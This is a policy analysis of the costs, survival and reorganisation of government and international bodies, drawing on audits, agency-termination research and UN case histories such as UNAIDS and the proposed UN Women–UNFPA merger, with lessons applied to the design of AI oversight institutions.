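Lewis found that an agency's risk of being terminated at any given time was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party from the one in office at its creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. It was highest for agencies that one party had created while in full control, once the other party gained full control. Those agencies were then about 20% less likely to survive for ten years.

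Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard of termination of agencies created by executive action. This supports the idea that a strong legal basis protects a body, but also shows that the protection is limited. Lewis points out that if agencies end often, their founders cannot rely on structure alone to bind later governments. The comparison may also overstate the effect of a statute, because an agency whose founding law won enough votes to pass probably had more supporters to begin with.

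In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asks what happens if agencies insulated from presidential control last longer than others. Over time, the agencies that remain would increasingly be those that presidents find hardest to direct. A government that protected its AI bodies very well could have the same problem.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same agencies to study how the risk of termination changes with age. They found that it rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency starts work, and then falls. This differs from an older theory that agencies are in most danger at birth and become safer as they build up support, and from another view, which implied that they are safest at birth because the coalition that created them is still in power.

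They explain this by how politicians learn. An agency rarely makes the news, and usually only when it has done something wrong. Closing it is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen enough to be fairly sure it is failing. Once an agency has gone for years without a serious failure, they have less reason to close it. The theory also predicts that governments will close fewer agencies when money is short, because closure costs money at first. Agencies were less likely to end when the deficit was high, as predicted.

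If AI institutes follow the same pattern, those founded in 2023 will be most at risk of being closed around 2028. But Lewis left advisory bodies out of his data, and many AI bodies are advisory. Governments can usually close advisory bodies more easily, so their risk may be higher and peak earlier.

### Do sunset clauses work?

A body with a sunset clause closes if legislators do nothing, so its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to close it.

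The US Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, shows how much it can matter whether a body's legal authority expires. Between 1951 and 1977 the Board returned about a billion dollars to taxpayers and cost about $100 million to run. According to Libgober, Congress had to reauthorise it often, and sometimes cut its budget or added loopholes for contractors when it did so. In 1976, after lobbying by the defence industry, Congress failed to renew it. Over the next three years, members proposed bills to extend, close and strengthen the Board, but none came to a vote. The Board lost its legal authority, and its funding ran out in March 1979. Under a permanent law, it would have survived this deadlock. Its opponents may have had enough votes to abolish it by then anyway, since the Senate rejected a three-month extension by two to one.

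US states have used sunset laws much more widely. Colorado passed the first one in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Texas, which passed its law in 1977, has one of the most active systems. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews each agency about every twelve years, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies this way and merged dozens more, but it has renewed most of those it reviewed. We cannot tell from these closures how much the sunset law achieved, because the legislature might have closed some of the agencies without it.

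The two-year charters of US federal advisory committees come up for renewal far more often. About 430 of the committees that existed in fiscal year 2023 were not required by statute. If most of these depend on a two-year renewal, officials make roughly 200 renewal decisions a year and probably do not examine each one closely. The two-year default term had been in force for two decades when the president issued the 1993 order to cut discretionary committees by a third. That order would have been less necessary if regular renewals had been removing unneeded committees.

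The value of reviews depends on how often they lead to useful changes. Suppose a review costs £100,000, including the time of the body's own staff, and closing an unnecessary body saves £1 million. Reviews then pay for themselves only if at least one in ten leads to a justified closure or equally valuable improvements. If reviewers renew 19 bodies out of 20 without changing anything, they would do better to review fewer bodies more carefully. A quick first check, such as whether a body has met or published anything in the past year, could help them choose which ones.

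There is even less evidence on sunset clauses in international organisations. Only four of the 218 endings that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted happened because a treaty expired. Most founding treaties have no end date, so the low count does not show that the clauses fail. To judge them, one would need to know how many organisations had an end date and how many of those were renewed.

Comparing bodies with and without sunset clauses is also hard, because founders do not assign the clauses at random. Lewis found that agencies designed to be temporary had almost four times the hazard of termination of others. But many of them, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, had a limited job and would probably have closed soon after finishing it anyway. Founders may also accept a sunset clause because opponents demand one, in which case the body faces more opposition than usual from the start. A better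 test would compare similar bodies before and after a new law gave some of them an end date.

### Survival and performance

Debre and Dijkstra note that an organisation's survival is weak evidence of whether it solves the problems it was set up to solve. Among UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Ministers were more likely to close agencies that previous ministers had created.

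A body may be in more danger when it starts to do its job well. Libgober suggests that the defence industry tolerated the Renegotiation Board while it was weak. In the 1970s Goodwin Chase, a member of the Board, exposed its failings and later became its chairman. The Board recovered noticeably more money in its last years. An AI regulator that began to impose serious costs on large companies could face similar opposition, and a renewal date would give those companies a convenient time to act against it.

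Poor performance can also lead a government to give an agency's work to a more powerful body. In the early 1970s, critics attacked the Commodity Exchange Authority, a small agency in the Agriculture Department, for its weak supervision of futures markets. Congress considered the work too important to stop, so in 1974 it replaced the agency with a more powerful commission and moved the staff there. In a list of terminated agencies, this would look much like a case where Congress had abolished an agency as punishment for failing.

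Libgober used federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to study what happened to staff when Congress closed an agency that it thought had been serving special interests. Closure usually neither made them more likely to leave government nor reduced their pay. The threat of closure may therefore do little to make civil servants work better. For the same reason, a sunset clause may put off fewer recruits than one might fear, at least where a government can offer its staff other jobs. An engineer who leaves an AI company to join a small international secretariat has no guarantee of another job if it closes.

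## Measured costs and savings of government mergers

Governments often merge public bodies but seldom record what the mergers cost or achieve. Most available figures come from auditors, who can count redundancy payments and rent on empty offices but usually cannot tell what would have happened without the merger. A reform of Danish local government allows a better comparison, although it concerned local services rather than regulation.

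### Ninety reorganisations in four years

The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 reorganisations of British departments and arm's-length bodies between May 2005 and June 2009. The auditors surveyed the 51 most significant ones and put their gross cost at £780 million, or about £15 million each. The bodies reported £550 million of this, and the auditors estimated the rest from similar reorganisations because many bodies had listed changes without giving their cost. Staff costs made up 41% of the total, mostly redundancy payments and pay rises for people who earned less than their new colleagues.

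The £780 million figure is probably too low because it leaves out the 42 reorganisations that the auditors did not survey, much of what parent departments spent, and the work lost while staff adjusted. A third of the bodies reported a short-term fall in productivity, and three fifths reported a fall in morale.

The benefits are much harder to establish. None of the six departments that answered the question had set measures for the benefits they wanted, whereas 73% of the 31 arm's-length bodies had. Two of the six did not expect the benefits ever to exceed the costs. One finance director told the auditors that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were".

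The merger of three equality commissions into the Equality and Human Rights Commission shows how a merger can waste money. The old commissions paid £11 million to 185 employees who left early, but the new body had little say over who went. It opened in October 2007 with 140 fewer staff than it needed. It then paid £0.3 million to rehire, as consultants, seven people who had just received £0.6 million in severance pay. An AI testing body could easily make the same mistake, since its best engineers would find other jobs most quickly.

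Some mergers seem to save money. The health department set out to save four pounds for every pound it spent on closing and merging its arm's-length bodies. It spent £61 million and was on course to save £255 million by 2008–09. However, WiredGov's *Releasing resources to the frontline* reports that more than half of the staff reduction came from transferring posts out of the sector, which lowers the merged bodies' costs but leaves someone else to pay for those posts.

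Early cost estimates can also be far too low. In 2012 the UK government was abolishing 262 public bodies, and the Cabinet Office had expected the transition to cost £425 million. Johnstone (2012) reported in *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO* that the National Audit Office thought it could cost up to £830 million, plus up to £400 million in continuing costs. Many of these bodies were closing rather than merging, but both involve redundancies, leases and pensions.

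### Estimating lost output

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates the cost of the disruption with a rule of thumb, which assumes that 20% of staff lose 20% of their productivity for ten months (Johnstone, 2019, *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*). This comes to a thirtieth of the yearly pay bill (0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12). For the business and energy department that the government formed by merger in 2016, the rule gives a loss of £34 million, on top of direct costs of about £15 million.

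The institute calls the rule conservative, but it is an assumption, not a measurement. If half the staff lost 20% of their productivity for two years, the loss would be six times as large. This is plausible, since the Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* quotes a senior official who said the 2016 department took about two years to work properly as one organisation.

Aligning salaries can cost more than lost productivity. The creation of the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost about £173 million: £140 million for aligning salaries, £24 million in lost productivity and £9 million for setting up the department. An AI institute that pays its engineers more than ordinary civil servants could face the same problem if it merged with a conventional regulator. The merged body would have to raise the regulator's salaries, cut the institute's or accept unequal pay for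 similar work.

The Institute for Government considers the Department for Work and Pensions one of the more successful mergers. Officials compared two ways of combining the old departments and ran local trials before the prime minister decided. The institute's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) warns that a new department generally needs at least two years to settle and at least three to start producing the expected benefits.

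### Joining diplomacy and development

In September 2020 the UK government merged the Foreign & Commonwealth Office with the Department for International Development, which managed most of the country's foreign aid. The National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of the Foreign & Commonwealth Office (FCO)* (2024) puts the direct cost at at least £24.7 million over three years. This figure depends heavily on which costs are counted. The new department first published a cost of £27.6 million for 2021–22 alone, then reduced it to £12.8 million by leaving out two large computer programmes. It decided that indirect costs were too difficult to track.

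The first plan contained 59 streams of work, and covered fixing the old departments' existing problems as well as joining them. Seven people directed the work between the merger and April 2023, some for only a few months. In 2022 the department cut the plan to seven essential programmes, such as a single pay system, and completed them by April 2023. A group merging AI bodies might do well to start with a similarly short list.

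The staff engagement survey score fell from 67% in 2020 to 61% in 2022, then recovered to 66% in 2023, slightly above the civil service median. Yearly turnover among senior civil servants rose from 7.6% in 2019–20 to 11.7% in 2022–23, according to Dunton (2025). The merger may not explain all of this, because the auditors compared the new department with the old Foreign Office, and the aid department had already been losing about 11% of its staff a year. But the new department rated its loss of development expertise as a "severe" risk.

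The evidence conflicts on whether the merger improved the department's work. The auditors found that diplomats and aid specialists, working together, responded better to an Ebola outbreak in Uganda. The department said the merger had strengthened its response to the war in Ukraine, but Dunton reports that computer problems linked to the merger hampered that response.

The two old departments spent £13.5 billion in 2019–20, and the merged one spent £10.4 billion in 2022–23. This fall is a poor measure of what the merger saved, because most of it came from cuts to the aid budget, which the government attributed to the economic effects of the pandemic. The number of staff rose by 556 between the merger and January 2024.

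### The US Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 and combined 22 agencies. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, put the department's integration on its list of high-risk government activities. The office noted that such a change can take large organisations five to seven years.

Ten years later, the auditors judged that the department had made enough progress for them to narrow the entry to its management functions, such as finance, technology and staffing. In 2023, twenty years after the merger, they narrowed it again to technology and financial management, where integration was still causing concern. These reviews are little evidence of whether one department kept the country safer than 22 agencies would have. Merging two or three AI councils would be far simpler, but combining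 their accounts and computer systems could still take much longer than giving them one name and director.

### How long Ofcom took to pay for itself

The best British figures on a merger of regulators come from Ofcom, which replaced five bodies in December 2003. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) identified one-off costs of £79.3 million, including £18.5 million for buildings that were no longer needed. Before the merger, the government had estimated only the cost of preparation, at £5 million. The planners also spent about £4.5 million on a consultancy project, much of which Ofcom's first chief executive then reworked because he had a different plan.

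The time a merger takes to pay for itself is:

years to recover = (one-off cost + value of lost output) / yearly saving

The auditors projected what the five old regulators would have cost if they had continued, and compared this with Ofcom's costs.

| Year | Projected cost of the five regulators | Cost of Ofcom | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | £139m | £122m | £17m |
| 2005–06 | £142m | £129m | £13m |
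| 2006–07 (forecast) | £146m | £130m | £16m |

The average saving is about £15.3 million a year. Nobody recorded the lost output, so the next table shows estimates under three assumptions, based on the old regulators' staff costs of £46.5 million a year. It also shows the results if the savings are only half as large.

| Lost output | Years to recover with full savings | Years to recover with half the savings |
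|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| The Institute for Government's rule (£1.6m) | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| All staff lose a fifth of their productivity for a year (£9.3m) | 5.8 | 11.6 |

The size of the saving matters much more here than the lost output. But the table values lost work at staff cost, and a regulator's decisions can be worth far more than the wages it pays. A six-month delay in an important ruling could cost consumers more than the whole merger.

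Halving the savings is reasonable. The projected costs of the old regulators include £8 million a year for value-added tax, which Ofcom must pay but three of the five did not. The tax goes back to the government, so including it makes sense when comparing the resources each arrangement uses. But the people who fund Ofcom saved only about £7 million a year.

Later figures are more encouraging. The National Audit Office's *The effectiveness of converged regulation* (2010) found that Ofcom's running costs in 2009–10 were 27% below those of its predecessors, after adjusting for inflation, tax and new duties. On this evidence, the merger that created Ofcom had probably recovered its cost by then.

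Ofcom put the savings from its five largest efficiency measures at £48.2 million, but its auditors accepted only £22.5 million. For example, Ofcom had cut its central operations staff from 134 to 92, saving £2.9 million, and counted that amount again every year. A payback calculation can reasonably count a saving in each year that it lasts, but Ofcom kept counting the full amount while staff numbers were rising again.

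The auditors could not judge whether Ofcom gave value for money overall, because it had never clearly defined success. Average monthly spending on a set of phone and broadband services fell from £91 to £76 between 2003 and 2005, but technology and competition were also changing. Several people in the industry believed that the old regulators could not have opened BT's telephone lines to rival companies as Ofcom did. If the merger lowered household bills by 10 pence a month, 25 million households would save £30 million a year in total, about twice the saving in running costs. Nobody knows whether it did, so the accounts may omit the merger's largest effect.

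### Danish municipalities with and without mergers

Denmark reduced its municipalities from 271 to 98 in 2007 by merging 239 of them into 66 new ones. The other 32 stayed as they were. Blom-Hansen and colleagues studied the effects in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (2016).

Municipalities that choose to merge often differ from those that do not. They may be short of money, for example, and their later spending could reflect that rather than the merger. In Denmark, however, the national government put strong pressure on all small municipalities to merge at the same time. They had some choice of partner but little say in whether to merge, so the municipalities that did not merge could serve as a comparison group.

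The researchers compared the change in spending in merged municipalities with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. If spending per resident rises by 5% in merged municipalities and by 8% in the others, the estimated effect of merging is a 3% saving. A recession or a new national law does not distort the result if it affects both groups equally. The method assumes that spending would have followed the same trend in both groups without the reform, but researchers can compare those trends only for the years before it.

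The municipal mergers produced no overall saving. Merged municipalities spent less on administration but more on programmes for unemployed people. Size made no clear difference to spending on most services, including schools and care for the elderly. These results exclude the one-off costs of merging, so the reform as a whole may have lost money.

Most of Ofcom's savings came from buildings and staffing levels. Merged AI bodies could likewise save on directors, offices and payroll systems, but testing a model for dangerous abilities would take about as much work as before, unless the bodies had been duplicating each other's tests.

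### Reorganising again and again

A merger that needs five years to recover its cost loses money if the government reorganises the body again after two. This happens regularly in the UK. By 2010, 13 of the 25 departments created there since 1980 no longer existed. The US created only two in that time and kept both. The UK's Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills lasted from 2007 to 2009, and the government closed it before all its staff were on the same terms. A union leader told Dunton that sorting out the differences in pay and conditions took years.

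The Ofcom figures give a rough idea of how stable a merged body needs to be. If the body saves £15.3 million in each year it completes without another reorganisation, and nothing afterwards, its expected savings exceed the original £79.3 million only when the chance of another reorganisation is below about 16% a year. If the savings are half as large, that chance must be below about 9%. These limits are slightly too strict, because some savings, such as those from closing an unneeded office, can outlast the body.

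Repeated change may also affect how people work. In *More reforms, less innovation?* (2017), Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen found that public organisations in Flanders with a history of repeated structural reform had cultures less favourable to innovation. One explanation is that people who feel threatened fall back on familiar routines and avoid risks. *Just keep silent* (2020), by the same researchers and two colleagues, linked successive reforms to employees keeping quiet to protect themselves.

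The evidence is not conclusive, since governments may reorganise some bodies repeatedly because of existing problems. But it would be especially harmful if staff kept quiet in an AI testing body, which depends on them to report awkward results and invent new tests as models change.

The UK government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI, in February 2023 and gave it several digital teams in 2024. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved it, and the official *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) announced that its functions would go to other departments. Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new prime minister's office. Dunlop objects in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department had just recovered from the disruption of being set up. By the Institute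 for Government's estimate, its benefits should have started to appear around the time it closed.

### Applying the figures to AI bodies

Most AI bodies are much smaller than the departments in these audits, so merging them should cost less, but there is also less to save. The smallest of Ofcom's predecessors, the Broadcasting Standards Commission, had 21 staff and a budget of £3.9 million. If a merger cut the costs of an AI council of that size by a quarter, it would save about £1 million a year. The merger would then recover its cost within five years only if it cost no more than about £5 million, including lost output. New computer systems and legal advice could use up much of that. Moving a small council into a host's existing offices and systems would be cheaper, if the host had room.

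With savings this small, the quality of the council's work will usually matter more than the money. A merger that helps two testing teams find more of the dangerous flaws in models may be worthwhile even if it never saves anything, but no saving on rent would make up for finding fewer. Founders can tell whether a merger improved the work only if they record each team's performance beforehand, such as how long it takes to test a model and how many serious flaws it finds. They would also need to allow for changes in the models, since finding fewer flaws could mean that the models are safer or that the tests are worse.

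The auditors' 2010 report recommends that, when a government reorganises departments, most staff should stay in their old organisations for two years while reporting lines change and a small team supports the ministers. The government would then review the arrangement before deciding whether to make a more permanent change. Two AI councils could try this under a joint director while keeping their separate contracts and computer systems. Two years is a long time in AI, but the permanent mergers in these audits often took at least that long to settle.

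## Case histories of global bodies that were replaced, merged or closed

Histories of individual bodies can show why a reorganisation happened and who could have stopped it, which auditors' cost figures rarely do. These histories can also show the order of events and what was lost in the move to a successor. They cannot show how often such changes succeed, and a single history cannot establish which of many circumstances caused the result.

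Famous cases are atypical. People still write about the League of Nations because it failed to prevent a world war, and about the ozone treaties because they worked. Most of the international organisations that have ended since 1815 were far more obscure.

### The League of Nations

Governments founded the League of Nations in 1920 to keep the peace. Most of its important decisions needed unanimity, and members could amend its founding treaty, the Covenant, only if every state on the League's Council ratified the change. Several great powers were also outside it. The United States never joined, Japan and Germany announced their departure in 1933, Italy did so in 1937, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. Because of this history, the US and the Soviet Union had little interest in reviving the League by 1945, so governments wrote a new treaty instead.

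The UN Charter came into force in October 1945, while the League of Nations still existed. The Covenant had no procedure for closing the League, so the League's Assembly met in April 1946 and voted to end it. A board of nine people then spent 15 months settling its affairs.

The UN received the League of Nations' buildings in Geneva, its library and its archives, but was more selective about its functions. The General Assembly agreed to look after the League's treaties and to examine its technical work, but said it would consider political duties one at a time. The International Labour Organization, which had its own members and governing body, survived as a UN agency. Under the statute of the new International Court of Justice, disputes that older treaties sent to the League's court would go to the new court instead.

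No such clause covered the League's supervision of former German and Ottoman territories. South Africa, which governed South West Africa under this system, argued that its duty to report on the territory had ended with the League. In 1950 the International Court advised that the duty continued and that the UN could take over the supervision. South Africa rejected this opinion, and the dispute lasted until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990. An AI inspectorate's successor could have the same trouble if a government claimed to have agreed only to inspections by the old body.

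Historians long treated the League mainly as a failure. More recent research, which the historian Susan Pedersen surveyed in 2007, focuses more on its work on health, refugees and economic statistics. Much of this work continued under the UN, so the change was greater in security than in technical work. The UN's later record on war is weak evidence of whether replacing the League was wise, because nuclear weapons and the Cold War also affected that record.

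### The Commission on Human Rights

The UN replaced its Commission on Human Rights much faster. By the early 2000s, governments with poor human rights records were seeking seats partly to protect themselves from criticism. Libya chaired the Commission in 2003, and Sudan won re-election in 2004 while its forces and allied militias were killing civilians in Darfur.

In March 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed replacing the Commission on Human Rights with a smaller council whose members would need a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. A year later the Assembly created the Human Rights Council by 170 votes to 4, but candidates for seats needed votes from only a majority of all UN members. The US voted against creating the Council because it considered the safeguards on membership too weak. The Commission ended on 16 June 2006, and the Council met three days later.

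| | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 53 | 47 |
| Who elects them | The 54 states on the UN's Economic and Social Council | All UN member states |
| Limit on terms | None | Two three-year terms in a row |
| Suspension of a member | No procedure | Two-thirds vote in the General Assembly |
| Regular meetings | One six-week session a year | At least three sessions and ten weeks a year |
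| Which states it reviews | Those it chose to discuss | Every UN member in turn |

The Council also inherited the Commission's independent experts, who investigate particular countries or subjects. It reviewed their mandates in its first year and kept nearly all of them, but ended those on Belarus and Cuba.

Membership improved slightly at best. In the first election Iran stood and lost, and Sudan did not stand. But China, Cuba, Russia and Saudi Arabia all won seats, and Libya won one in 2010. The power to suspend members has been useful in extreme cases. The Assembly suspended Libya in 2011 after its government attacked protesters, and Russia in 2022 after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

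Elections to the UN Human Rights Council can keep a government out only if enough other states stand. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and its members often agree to put forward just enough candidates to fill them. In 2016 three states competed for two Eastern European seats, and Russia lost by two votes. In 2020 five states competed for four Asian seats, and Saudi Arabia lost. In October 2025, 14 states stood for 14 seats. A rule requiring more candidates than seats might have changed the membership more than the new voting procedure did.

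The regular review of every state was a clearer change, because powerful countries could no longer avoid discussion by having enough allies. They can still decide which recommendations to accept, and the US did not attend its own review in November 2025.

The Council also had a review clause that required the General Assembly to reconsider the Council's status within five years. In 2011 the Assembly left the status unchanged and postponed the next decision until some time between 2021 and 2026. The states reviewing the Council also elected its members, and they had little reason to make elections harder for themselves.

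### The ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. This cut soon proved too small.

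Governments added to the Montreal Protocol rather than replacing it. Separate expert panels began assessing the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the parties soon merged the technology and economics panels. The Protocol requires a new assessment at least every four years. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries meet their obligations. Industrial and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group.

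The Protocol's most unusual feature is its adjustment clause, in Article 2. It lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without asking each country to ratify the change. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert panels report on the science and on possible substitutes.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
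3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them, six months after formal notice.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990, so the two are easy to compare.

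| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in 1990 | The parties would end their use of CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it | The treaty covered more chemicals and gained a fund |
| Who had to comply | Every party | Only parties that ratified |
| Time until it took effect | About 8 months | About 25 months, and longer for countries that ratified late |

In 1992 another adjustment brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The parties have adjusted the Protocol several more times, always by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have helped them agree, since a single country knew it could not block a change forever.

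The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is the clearest precedent for an AI treaty that adapts. Adjustments take effect without ratification, and a state that dislikes one has to comply or leave the treaty. States know this procedure before they join, just as firms know in advance how rules will be revised under planned adaptive regulation. Technical changes to several shipping conventions also take effect without ratification, but a state that objects in time is not bound by them. An AI treaty could let its parties lower, without ratification, the amount of training computation above which a model needs testing, and require ratification for any wholly new duty.

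The clause would be harder to use for AI. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, but two models trained with equal computation can differ greatly in what they can do. Tightening a limit on computation does not help if computation is the wrong thing to measure, and changing what the treaty measures might require an amendment.

Governments may also resist giving other states this much power in advance. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce, as law, later decisions by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The ruling shows how domestic law can limit the effect of an international meeting's decisions, although it did not concern the adjustment clause.

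The Protocol's parties have ended about 99% of their use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and its scientific panel expected in 2022 that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover by about 2040. It is impossible to tell how much of this the adjustment clause achieved, because other factors also helped. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes became available quickly, and the parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air, which would not work for secret AI training runs. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China.

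### The creation of UN Women

Before 2010, four small UN entities worked on women's rights: a policy division, a research institute, the office of a special adviser and a fund for projects. Their work overlapped, and none had both high rank in the UN and a large budget. In 2006, an expert panel proposed combining them. The General Assembly merged them into UN Women in July 2010, and the new body started work the following January.

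The Assembly avoided reopening old arguments about women's rights by moving the existing mandates unchanged. Its resolution set up the new body by "consolidating and transferring" the four entities' mandates and functions. This saved time, but left the new managers to decide how policy work, coordination within the UN and projects in individual countries should fit together.

Member states had recognised $500 million a year as the minimum that UN Women needed, about twice the combined budget of the entities it replaced. It received less than half of that in 2011 and took most of the decade to reach the full amount. In 2024 it spent $669 million, or roughly $465 million in 2010 dollars, which was still below the original minimum.

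In *UNFPA-UN Women Merger Cost Benefit Analysis*, McGovern, Bencomo and Babbar (2026) used the UN's budget papers to put the cost of the merger that created UN Women at $18–20 million or more over three years. They found only one documented saving, a 12% cut in rent for the New York office. In 2012 the UN's financial advisers warned that the cost estimates at the time were unreliable and that actual costs had been higher. UN Women was still paying transition costs and building its regional offices two years after the merger.

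The analysis was written for a coalition that opposes another merger, but the lack of recorded savings is consistent with the British audits. The lack of savings is not strong evidence that creating UN Women was a mistake, because its founders mainly wanted a stronger body rather than a cheaper one. It is harder to tell whether they got one. UN Women grew far larger than the four entities had been, but nobody knows how much donors would have given them if they had stayed separate. Donors have also already decided how UN Women must use all but 16.9% of its income, so its head may have less power to set priorities than the organisation's structure suggests.

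### UN80 and the attempt to close UNAIDS

The UN returned to mergers and closures in 2025, this time largely to save money. Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 reform programme during a severe funding shortage, made worse by US cuts. By April 2026 the programme had 86 actions, according to UN News' *UN80 Initiative enters ‘delivery phase’, as Member States review progress* (2026).

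UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed closing UNAIDS, which has coordinated the UN's work on HIV since 1996. It has a secretariat and eleven "cosponsors", ten UN agencies and the World Bank, which do much of the technical work. UNAIDS was already shrinking when Guterres made his proposal. DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans* reports that its board had agreed to cut the secretariat's staff by more than half, the lead cosponsors from eleven to six and the countries with UNAIDS offices from 84 to 54. Devex's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* adds that the discussions then taking place might have led to the secretariat closing by 2030.

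In September 2025 Guterres proposed to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026. UNAIDS had no sunset clause that would end it on that date, so closing it required a decision. According to UNAIDS (2025), the leaders of its board replied that his proposals were not binding and that the governing bodies would decide. The board reaffirmed its own slower plan in October and set up a working group in December.

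Supporters of closing UNAIDS argued that the UN could no longer afford a separate secretariat and that other agencies could absorb its work. Opponents argued that HIV programmes were losing money and needed more coordination. The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset* set out the position of the charities and patient groups represented on the board, who said they were defending leadership and coordination rather than an institution.

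Without a central office, the eleven cosponsors would have to divide the work among themselves, but a large secretariat is an expensive way to connect them. As a compromise, the working group suggested that a much smaller "hub" keep leadership, coordination, data and support for communities, while the cosponsors take over the technical work.

On 26 October 2026 the board rejected closure and chose this option. The vote was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the secretariat had by then shrunk from 608 staff to 294 and had a budget of $85.1 million for the year. The board asked for a fully costed plan, but the executive director, who has to set up the team to write it, leaves at the end of December.

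After the board's vote, the Economic and Social Council still had to make a decision, which the United Nations had scheduled for November, and the cosponsoring agencies have to decide separately whether and how to take part. In mid-November, after the vote, health ministers from southern Africa warned that a disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS by 2030, UNAIDS (2026) reported.

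Even a failed proposal to close a body can do damage. The oversight committee of UNAIDS (2025) heard that the proposal to close the programme had created uncertainty about its future while managers were already cutting staff. But the threat may have made it easier for the board to agree on a smaller secretariat. The funding crisis also put pressure on the board to cut the secretariat, so the two effects are hard to separate.

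### Merging UN Women again

Guterres also wants to merge UN Women with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, population data and violence against women. UNFPA spent about $1.53 billion in 2024, more than twice as much as UN Women. The United Nations' *Strategic Merger Assessment of UNFPA and UN Women* (April 2026) found that the two mandates were distinct and overlapped little in practice, but called a merger "technically sound" under certain conditions, including protection for both mandates. It estimated that a merger would save $32–38 million a year.

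The boards of UNFPA and UN Women asked for more evidence, and the consultancy EY compared merging the agencies with keeping them separate but cooperating more closely. The table gives EY's estimates from the agencies' *Executive Board Requests under the UN80 Initiative* (2026). The last row is calculated from those estimates, assuming savings continue at the 2030 level.

| | Merger | Closer cooperation |
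|---|---|---|
| Yearly savings by 2030 | $27.7m to $35.1m | $9.7m to $15.4m |
| One-off cost | $36.9m to $69.2m | $22.5m to $39.6m |
| Net result, 2027–2030 | −$9.9m to +$38.2m | −$18.8m to +$10.5m |
| Year when savings overtake costs | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 to 2032 |

On these figures, the merger costs more at first but pays off slightly sooner. Linking the two computer systems would cost $13.2–16.7 million under either option, so cooperation is not as cheap as it looks. EY had only about two and a half weeks for the work, called its estimates rough and declined to rank the options overall.

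McGovern and colleagues had already disputed the UN team's higher figure. They argue that the two headquarters spend about $55 million a year on administration, so even a 30% cut would save only $16.5 million. They put the realistic maximum for all savings at $10–20 million. EY expected to save even less on headquarters administration and oversight, at most $8.5 million, but about $12 million by having one head instead of two in each of 45 countries. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the two directors in a country do the same job. EY warns that similar posts are not necessarily duplicates.

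McGovern and colleagues also say that the net savings would be zero because the merged agency would have to reinvest them. This objection is weak because moving money from administration to health services still benefits the people who use those services, even if donors pay the same total.

Donors' reaction could matter more than any of these savings, but EY left it out. The two agencies together spend about $2.2 billion a year, and the merger would save at most 1.6% of that. A lasting 2% fall in donations would cost them $44 million a year, more than the merger would save. Of 15 significant donors, 13 already give to both agencies, and some might give a merged agency less than they now give the two combined. PassBlue's *Doubts Risks Abound Over a Possible Merger of 2 UN Entities* (2026) reports that an internal UN assessment also warned that a hasty merger could weaken funders' confidence.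 But donors are cutting aid anyway, and staying separate would not protect the agencies from that.

Supporters of merging UN Women and UNFPA care about influence as well as money. They expect one large agency to speak for women with more authority and to connect global promises with services in each country. Cullinan's *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* (2026) describes a letter from more than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals who fear that a merger would create "one larger, more exposed target" and let governments hostile to reproductive rights attack both mandates at once.

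The General Assembly could copy its 2010 wording and transfer both mandates unchanged. That would protect them on paper, provided nobody insisted on negotiating the text. The risk that someone will is probably greater now than in 2010, because reproductive health is one of the most disputed subjects at the UN and any member state can propose changes to a draft resolution.

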